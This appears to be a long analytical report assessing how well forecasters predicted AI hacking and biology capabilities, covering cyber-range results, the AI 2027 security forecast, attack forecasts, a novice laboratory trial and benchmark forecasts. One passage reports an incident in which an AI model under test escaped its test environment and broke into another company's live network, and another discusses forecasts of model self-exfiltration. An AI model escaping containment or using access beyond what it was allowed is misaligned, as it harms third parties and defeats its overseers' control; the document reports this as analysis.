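AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. It also notes that no security team was watching and that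 a setup error gave the model a head start.

Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". This expectation can't be scored because it had no date or probability. But AISI had built the range and had tested models on hacking since 2023. If AISI was surprised, better knowledge of current models would not have been enough to keep the survey's respondents from being surprised too.

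### How far ahead of trend was Mythos Preview?

Some commentators thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and fitting a straight line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Part of the public disagreement arose because some benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others came from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected companies.

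Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well models write exploits. Its researchers were less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

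So the jump came in the ability that had been keeping models below the survey's threshold, but it was too small to explain the gap between 2026 and the forecasts. If progress otherwise continues at its usual rate, a model 7 months ahead of trend should move a forecast about 7 months earlier, for example from late 2029 to the first half of that year. Respondents whose forecasts now look years too late must also have expected slower progress in general, or thought the threshold was harder to reach than it now seems.

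### Has AI reached the threshold?

Halstead and Righetti write that their respondents' forecasts "now appear conservative". They do not think AI has met the bar, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. Anthropic gave access to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software. However, they find it difficult to rule out that an open-weight version at the same level, with no safeguards, would meet the bar.

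They have two further reasons for caution. Anthropic's testers had produced powerful exploits with Mythos Preview, but none that combined all four features. One exploit had three of them but lacked the fourth because the software it attacked runs on far fewer than 10 million systems. The testers were also experts with very large computing budgets, whereas the threshold concerns moderately skilled people working alone.

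Later models are stronger, but the evidence still doesn't show that they meet the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI classed the model as its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which Mathrubhumi describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step guidance. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's finding is more relevant than OpenAI's classification because elite exploits have to work against widely used software, much of which is well defended.

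The assumption about open weights will probably hold for less time than the forecasts did. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two recent open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar result from Epoch AI's index. If a gap of this size held for Mythos Preview, an open model would match it by about November 2026.

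AISI cautions that its measured gap does not predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps, and one test in July 2026 supports that caution. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model about to become open-weight, performed significantly below the best models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, but TechInformed reports that it scored 32% on the exploit-writing test and gained full ability to run its own code on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20.

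It is also unclear which event the respondents were predicting. They may have been predicting when AI would be able to give this much help, which a study could settle by giving hackers supervised access to a closed model, so release would not matter. Or they may have been predicting when anyone could get such help, which would also depend on someone releasing or stealing a suitable model. Respondents who read the question the second way could be right about AI's ability and still give a later year. Halstead and Righetti's reason for saying that AI has not met the bar fits the second reading, but the threshold mentions only "access", which also allows the first.

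### Why this differs from the virology case

Researchers could settle the main virology threshold within months because it was a score on an existing test. To settle Elite Exploit Uplift, they would have to recruit professional hackers, have them work full-time for three months with a model whose safeguards are off, and check whether the exploits they produced were elite. This would be expensive and would leave the researchers with a collection of extremely dangerous exploits.

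Given these medians, a study showing that AI had crossed the hacking threshold in 2026 would count less heavily against the forecasters than the virology result did. Assuming a constant monthly chance, as in the earlier estimate for the virology survey, a superforecaster whose median in August 2025 was the end of 2029 gave AI about a 20% chance of crossing the threshold by the end of 2026. An expert whose median was the end of 2031 gave it about 14%. Forecasters who expected steady progress towards a distant goal would have given lower chances. By the same method, though, a respondent to the virology survey gave AI no more than about a 3% chance of matching the best team as early as it did.

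The errors also have different causes. Virology respondents were mostly wrong about what models could already do, whereas hacking respondents seem to have been right about this. Models were weak at writing exploits in July 2025, but not nine months later. Looking up current scores would not have revealed that this change was coming. AISI had the scores, and in November 2025 it still estimated the trend at 8 months per doubling.

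The hacking threshold is also easier to reach than any virology threshold because an AI agent can write and test a hacker's code itself, while a novice with good advice on cell culture still has to do the lab work by hand. Once a model can produce an elite exploit on its own, the user's skill matters much less. Results from cyber ranges are therefore better evidence of uplift than a written virology test, even though they involve no human subjects. AI will more likely than not meet the threshold before 2029, the year superforecasters predicted, and the open release of a model at the level of GPT-6 Astra would probably be enough.

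### The *AI 2027* security forecast

One published forecast predicted much faster progress than the survey did. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the assumptions about hacking behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates until machines far outperform people. Dean defines an AI's "hacking horizon" as the working time a top professional team of five would need for tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts, at no greater cost than the team's. For the best internal model of a fictional leading US company, he forecast a horizon of 10 minutes in December 2024, 50 minutes in December 2025 and 5 hours in December 2026.

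AISI's measurements allow a rough check. An expert needs about 20 hours to complete the range The Last Ones, or 4 hours each for five people who divide the work perfectly. By June 2026 Mythos Preview was finishing it six times in ten, which puts the best model close to Dean's December figure about half a year early. But a single range is not a fair sample of hacking tasks, and this one contained no defenders. A top team would also probably work faster than the expert AISI had in mind, which would shorten the equivalent horizon. Still, a forecast that assumed extremely rapid progress came closer to what happened in 2026 than medians of 2029 and 2031 would suggest.

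The close match for 2026 is almost no evidence that the rest of Dean's forecast will be as accurate, because he used a different method for later dates. He derived the figures up to December 2026 by extrapolating scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition problems. For the period after models solve all of them, he tied hacking ability to how much AI would be speeding up AI research. His predicted horizon rises from 5 hours in December 2026 to 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours in December 2027.

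Dean also forecast attacks on AI companies. In his scenario, China steals the weights of the most advanced US model in early 2027, and by the end of that year US sabotage is slowing Chinese AI research by 40%. He drew partly on polls at security workshops, including one in November 2024 where 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from a US company before 2030. None of these forecasts is due yet. They are relevant to the GovAI threshold because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, and several of Halstead and Righetti's respondents worried about skilled groups stealing a model and selling elite exploits as a service.

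### Forecasts of attacks

Fewer people have tried to forecast the attacks themselves, and only one of the forecasts here has been resolved. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform that has since closed, asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack by a state would cause significant disruption to critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. On this question, 67 people made 327 forecasts (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*, 2025). The crowd's final probability was 4%, and the event did not happen.

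The last forecast before the question closed has a Brier score of 0.0016, which is excellent. But nearly all of the six months had already passed without a qualifying attack, so the score is weak evidence of foresight. A forecast from December would be a better test.

The question set a low threshold for disruption and AI use but required strong public evidence. An outage of two hours or a loss of more than $1 million could count as disruption, and phishing messages written by AI could count as substantial use of AI. However, credible sources had to report that the attackers used AI, and a government, a major security company or a similar body had to attribute the attack to a state. Victims often don't know how attackers got in, and governments may keep quiet about what they know, so "did not happen" means only that nobody publicly established that it did. Espionage did not count, although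 the question was prompted by Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Murphy and colleagues' expert panel forecast cybercrime losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the FBI's total for 2025, nearly $21 billion, and the median expert's forecasts under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

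| Year | Losses reported to the FBI if AI progress is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Both forecasts for 2031 are lower than recent growth would suggest. Losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and roughly doubled by 2025, growing about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $43 billion in 2028, which is between the two forecasts, and $86 billion in 2031, which is above both. The median expert therefore expected losses to grow more slowly over the whole period to 2031 than they had before, even if AI could match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The experts may have had good reasons to expect this, since growth of 27% a year cannot last forever. Many respondents named fraud using deepfakes and personalised messages as the main cause of future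 losses, so a forecast of total losses is only partly a forecast about hacking. A prudent upper figure for planning would be $93 billion in 2031, which is only slightly above the old trend. The experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses at least that high under rapid progress.

The same panel also forecast a much larger event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if it did happen, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035, or roughly a one-in-three chance overall by then. Cyberattacks were among the causes they mentioned most often. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of WannaCry or NotPetya could have done about $100 billion in damage, so a single successful worm might reach the damage threshold.

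### The attacks of late 2026

Reports of serious incidents multiplied after these forecasts. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions that by mid-August, about six weeks after the RAND question closed, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments, so it has an interest in the subject. It is unclear whether the attack would have qualified, because the report does not name the country or mention any disruption, but the timing shows how much the 4% forecast depended on the closing date.

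People began to call October's rush of disclosures of critical software flaws "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, but also suggests that the strain on emergency responders looks like a sign that the system is working. The number of disclosed flaws is an ambiguous measure of harm because defenders who use AI to find and fix flaws also increase it. Epoch AI's researchers had the same difficulty interpreting the spike in April and May.

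Lambert also mentions an incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in which hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. He doubts that cryptocurrency is a good guide to harm elsewhere, because the industry has a long history of thefts. Even so, the panel's forecasts for 2026 differ by only $6 billion between the slow and rapid scenarios, so one theft of that size, if victims reported it to the FBI, could make the total match the rapid scenario whether or not the thieves had used AI.

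Nobody in these studies seems to have estimated the probability of an event like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to Booz Allen, an AI model under test found unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. Halstead and Righetti modelled human attackers who use AI, and the RAND question covered only incidents involving a state. Dean came closest, putting the chance that a model could copy itself out of its developer's servers at under 1% for December 2026. But the model in July did not need to copy itself to do harm, and the test environment it escaped was probably much less secure than the data centres Dean had in mind.

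## Forecasts of a laboratory trial with novices

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices do laboratory work, whereas respondents to the virology and hacking surveys had underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were in. The median forecaster predicted that AI would more than double the share of novices who finished the core tasks, but about the same small share of each group finished them.

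### The trial

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, including o3. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines.

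Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells growing over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. Participants also had a warm-up task in handling tiny volumes of liquid and a later one in measuring RNA.

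The researchers told participants the goal of each task, but participants had to find a protocol themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers registered their main measure in advance. It was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, because someone who fails at any of them cannot make a virus. After the sessions had ended, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one. This change could only increase the number who passed, so the forecasts, which were too high, would have been at least as far off under the original mark.

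### How precise the result is

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially.

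Counts for the separate tasks show how much luck was involved. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the internet group, nine produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. Despite its large lead in producing the virus, the AI group came out behind overall because its successes on the two tasks happened to overlap less.

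The researchers had planned for a much larger effect. They chose the group sizes using success rates from pilot simulations, shown on the left of this table.

| Core task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
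| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the rates assumed in planning had been right, the trial would have had a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

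The table also shows that the researchers were wrong about where AI would help most. They expected the largest gain in assembling DNA and the smallest in growing cells, but the opposite happened. Assembling DNA begins with comparing sequences and choosing materials at a computer, which seems well suited to a language model. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a colleague.

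Several secondary results favoured AI. More participants succeeded at growing cells with AI than without it (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and significant (P = 0.025). However, that comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out after random assignment, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Participants with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the four tasks that followed the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

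Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered one because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished, but it uses far more of the trial's data than the nine successes alone. The most plausible reading of the trial is that AI helped modestly, though it may not have helped at all.

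### What the forecasters predicted

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
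| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were almost right about the internet group. Their forecast of 8% implied about six successes among 76 people, and there were five. The overall median forecast of 12% implied only about nine, and a group with a true success rate of 12% would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time by chance.

The forecasts for the AI group were much worse. The overall median of 27% implies 21 successes and the superforecasters' 16% implies about 12, but there were only four. If the true rate had been 16%, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been less than 0.5%, so bad luck does not explain the error even for the superforecasters, the most accurate group.

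The trial says less about the uplift they predicted, if uplift means a ratio. The overall medians imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25, the superforecasters' by 2 and the virologists' by 1.3. All of these are within the trial's confidence interval. The virologists, whose forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, implied a ratio almost identical to the 1.32 in the pooled analysis. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual virologist thought.)

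For judging danger, the gain in percentage points is more useful than the relative gain, because it determines how many more people could do the work. If AI doubles a success rate of 0.1%, it creates far fewer new threats than if it doubles a rate of 30%. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the trial's two groups runs from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. The overall median forecasts imply a gain of 15 points, the virologists' medians imply 10, and the superforecasters' medians imply 8. All three gains are above the interval, although the last only just.

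The researchers' own planning figures were less accurate than the median forecaster's for both groups. Hong and colleagues think the protocols were harder for novices than expert advisers and pilot tests had indicated. They also note that forecasters usually overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. Forecasters who know this could lower their first guess at any intervention's effect, even if they know nothing about viruses or AI.

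### How much the groups differed

Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but the statistical evidence for this ranking is weak. Parry and colleagues compared each group of forecasters with the others using a standard test, whose p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the groups did not differ. The virologists' median forecast for the AI group was 40%, against 20% for everyone else, and the comparison had a p-value of 0.065. For the internet group, the p-value was 0.179. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave p-values of 0.239 for the AI group and 0.727 for the internet group. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

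Parry and colleagues also redrew their sample of forecasters at random many times to see whether the order of the groups would hold. It held in more than 75% of the redraws, which they take as a sign that the ranking is robust. That seems generous, since the order could have changed in almost a quarter of them.

A different comparison gives stronger evidence that the virologists were less accurate. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers. The most accurate fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of having no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. However, the researchers chose the cut-off of a fifth after trying others, which weakens this evidence.

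All of these comparisons also depend on a single trial. The novices did worse than almost anyone expected, so forecasters who tended to give low numbers scored well. If the tasks had been easy, the virologists might have come first. One result can't show whether the forecasters who scored well had good judgment about this trial or generally doubt that things will work.

Still, it is surprising that the people who know the work best thought nearly a third of beginners would manage it alone in eight weeks. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, or pictured the students they usually teach, who have a supervisor to ask. In a METR (2026) post, one of the trial's researchers counts the figure for unaided novices among the trial's most useful results, because experts had disagreed about it so much. With this baseline, a gain of, say, 15 points in a later trial will be easier to interpret.

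### What the result did to estimates of outbreak risk

Before they knew the trial's result, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These 15 had already thought the risk was lower than the full group did, though the difference was small compared with the disagreement within the group.

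It was reasonable for the forecasters to revise their estimates of an outbreak only slightly, because the trial measured only one step towards an attack. They made much larger revisions to their estimates of whether novices could carry out the full procedure for making a virus, as they should if the trial was mainly informative about laboratory skill.

The forecasters' answers about future trials are harder to accept. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7% if, in a 2026 repeat, 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift. If half the novices with AI succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%. But before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025, and the median estimate of the risk was only 0.3%. A forecast of 27% should have come with a risk estimate closer to 0.7%. The mismatch may arise partly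 because different people supplied the two medians. Forecasters may also treat a hypothetical result as a reason to multiply their starting estimate, without asking whether they had already assumed a similar result.

The range of the forecasters' estimates was also much narrower in the second survey. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result. People who move towards the group's median will agree more even if the median is wrong, so the narrower range is not a reason to trust 0.2% more than 0.3%.

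### How a model can pass the test and not help

Participants with AI could use o3 as much as they liked, and o3 had already matched the best team of virologists on the VCT. But novices may struggle to ask good questions and may not recognise bad answers. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although pictures are one of the easiest ways to show a model a failing experiment.

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

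Novices' lack of skill is only part of the explanation, because the models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the first part of assembling the DNA, choosing the right pieces from a supplied set, which needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having chosen correctly, which suggested that they failed later, during the lab work.

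The notebooks, however, show that many participants had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method for joining the pieces. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 16% for the whole task.

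That 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the finding weakens the most common lesson people drew from the trial, that text cannot teach practical skills. At this step the models failed at a computer task, and developers can fix that kind of failure much sooner than they can teach someone manual skills.

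Other evidence does suggest that AI helps more with computer work than with laboratory work. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The gap is not limited to novices. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

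The trial shows that forecasters should not treat the date when AI reaches a test score as the date when it gives novices practical help. The virology survey's dates were too late, but assuming that novices were already getting help in the laboratory would also have been a mistake. METR concludes that AI posed less risk in biology in mid-2025 than most experts had inferred from test scores alone.

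### Older models, untrained people

The most obvious objection to relying on the trial now is that it used old models. The newest model participants could use for more than a few days was GPT-5, which they received around week five, and developers have since released several stronger generations. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

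The trial may also understate what a determined person could do with the same models. Participants had eight weeks of half-days, could not study the tasks at home, and had only four hours of training in using AI. METR suggests that people may take a long time to learn to use a model well, and that others may build tools on top of it months after its release. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, the researchers simplified the DNA task, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project.

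This objection is sound as a warning about present risk, but it doesn't excuse the forecasters. Parry and colleagues had asked them about this trial, with mid-2025 models and novices who received minimal instruction.

The same forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. After learning the 2025 result, they gave median forecasts of a 7% success rate for the AI group in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2026 forecast is barely above the 2025 success rate of people without AI, so the median forecaster expected almost no uplift from a year of progress.

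The range around the 2026 forecast, from 6% at the 25th percentile to 7.5% at the 75th, is also implausibly narrow if it is meant to describe the trial's result. In a group of 77, exactly five successes is the only result within that range. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a trial of this size would produce some other number about four times in five. The range makes more sense as a measure of how closely the forecasters agreed.

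Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis gives a reason to think that 7% is too low. If better models had given all 60 people who requested materials the right advice about the DNA, and 41% of them had then assembled it, about 25 people would have completed that step instead of 12. If a third of those had also completed the other core tasks, as in 2025, about eight people, or 11% of the group, would have finished all three. This estimate is generous for one step but assumes no improvement in the others, and it already matches the median forecast for 2030. A reasonable forecast for 2026 is probably nearer 10% than 7%, with a wide range. In a trial of the same size, 10% would still be too close to the internet group's 6.6% to distinguish reliably.

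Nobody has yet reported a newer trial of this kind. In September 2026 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the 2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues were writing about future trials. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, which would like a new one about every six months. METR considers the shortage of people who can run these trials a bigger obstacle than the money. Developers released four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was running, so a trial that started today would probably report on models that newer ones had already replaced.

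## One-year forecasts of cyber scores and company risk levels

Forecasts about test scores and company announcements can be checked the day the results are published, while a laboratory trial takes more than a year to produce a result. In late 2024, AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked people for forecasts of this kind about what would happen by 31 December 2025. It ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One question was about a hacking test, and four were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models.

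### Who answered

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) promoted it on Twitter, through their mailing list and among their contacts. Several well-known AI researchers published their own answers, which may have brought in some of their followers. *AI 2025 Forecasts* reports 421 respondents after filtering.

Epoch AI analysed the results and found that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would have an extremely bad effect, such as human extinction.

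The organisers did not select participants for knowledge of biology or security, or for a forecasting record. But the group is a useful comparison for the respondents to the virology survey, who answered during the same winter and mostly expected dangerous capabilities in the 2030s. If those respondents' forecasts were too late only because they expected slow progress in AI, AI Digest's readers, who expected fast progress, should have done much better on biology.

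### Scores on five benchmarks

In five of the questions, respondents predicted the best score that any AI system would achieve on a benchmark by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
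| Cybench | Hacking-competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the quality of the code a model starts with and 1 is the quality of an expert's solution, so scores can exceed 1. The RE-Bench forecast was almost exact, though the final figure covers only five of the seven problems. The OSWorld forecast was 12.6 points too low. Epoch AI had called that forecast fairly close when it believed the result was 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%.

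The pooled median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was close to the eventual result only because two groups of respondents were wrong in opposite directions. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. People who had answered before the announcement gave a median about 30 points too low, which was already below o3's reported score. Those who answered afterwards gave a median about 10 points too high.

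The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Its 40 problems come from professional competitions, where the fastest human team took between two minutes and 25 hours to solve each one. The model has to solve each problem without guidance on the intermediate steps. The median forecast was 62%, or about 25 problems. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 that Anthropic had set up.

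A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI guesses from these explanations that some relied on a general sense that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Many also expected companies not to report high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but Anthropic did report its score.

The organisers also contributed to the error. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured o1 at 45%, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, which would have missed by 10 points instead of 20. The outdated score could therefore explain about half the error, at least for respondents who started from it.

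In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that its staff, who were among those expecting the fastest progress, did particularly well on the Cybench question. However, two of the three he names did worst on RE-Bench and the third on SWE-bench Verified, because they predicted more progress than happened. Consistently forecasting high helps on some questions and hurts on others, just as consistently forecasting low helped in the laboratory trial. Over the five benchmarks, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

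That last result also weakens an inference that the AI Futures Project offers but calls naive. The group was about right on benchmarks, and its median date for human-level machines was 2030, so AI may be on track to reach that level in 2030. But respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so we can't use benchmark accuracy to judge who is right about 2030.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. About 81% of the 684 ranges for the five benchmarks did, which is almost perfect calibration. Cybench had the lowest share, at 70%. However, all the ranges for a given benchmark were checked against the same result, so there were in effect only five tests of the group's calibration.

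### What the risk levels meant

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sorts dangerous abilities into four categories and assigns each a level of Low, Medium, High or Critical. The levels in the survey apply to a model before OpenAI adds safeguards, and OpenAI's testers were to look for the worst case, including versions of the model tuned for misuse. A higher level meant stricter precautions. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to revise them.

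For each category, the organisers asked whether OpenAI would report a model one level higher by the end of 2025.

| Category | Rise | What the higher level required | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | Attackers save a lot of time on key steps, for example by working twice as fast | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | The model reliably carries out varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks on a small practice project | 65% | Yes |
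| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | An expert can develop a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training can create a threat | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | 40% | Void |

Two of these definitions contain an "or", so a model could qualify by meeting the easier condition. In late 2024, models already fixed more than half of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real projects, so the coding condition for Medium autonomy was probably within reach when the survey opened. Respondents' remaining 35% doubt may have been as much about what OpenAI would report as about what its models could do.

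### Scoring three answers

The Brier scores for the three settled questions are 0.16 for cybersecurity (0.4 squared), 0.1225 for autonomy (0.35 squared) and 0.49 for the chemical and biological question (0.7 squared). They average about 0.26, which is no better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and a well-calibrated group could easily have had this result. If the true probabilities had been 60%, 65% and 30%, the expected average Brier score would still have been about 0.23. The chance of all three levels rising would have been 12% if the events were independent, and higher if they tended to happen together, as is likely.

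The score would also have been fairly good, rather than worthless, if the organisers had settled the third question differently. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that it would resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced its framework the month before and now tracked biological and chemical abilities differently. Epoch AI later reported it as a Yes. If the organisers had kept to "ambiguous", the average over the other two questions would have been 0.14. If they had settled on No, the average over all three would have been 0.12.

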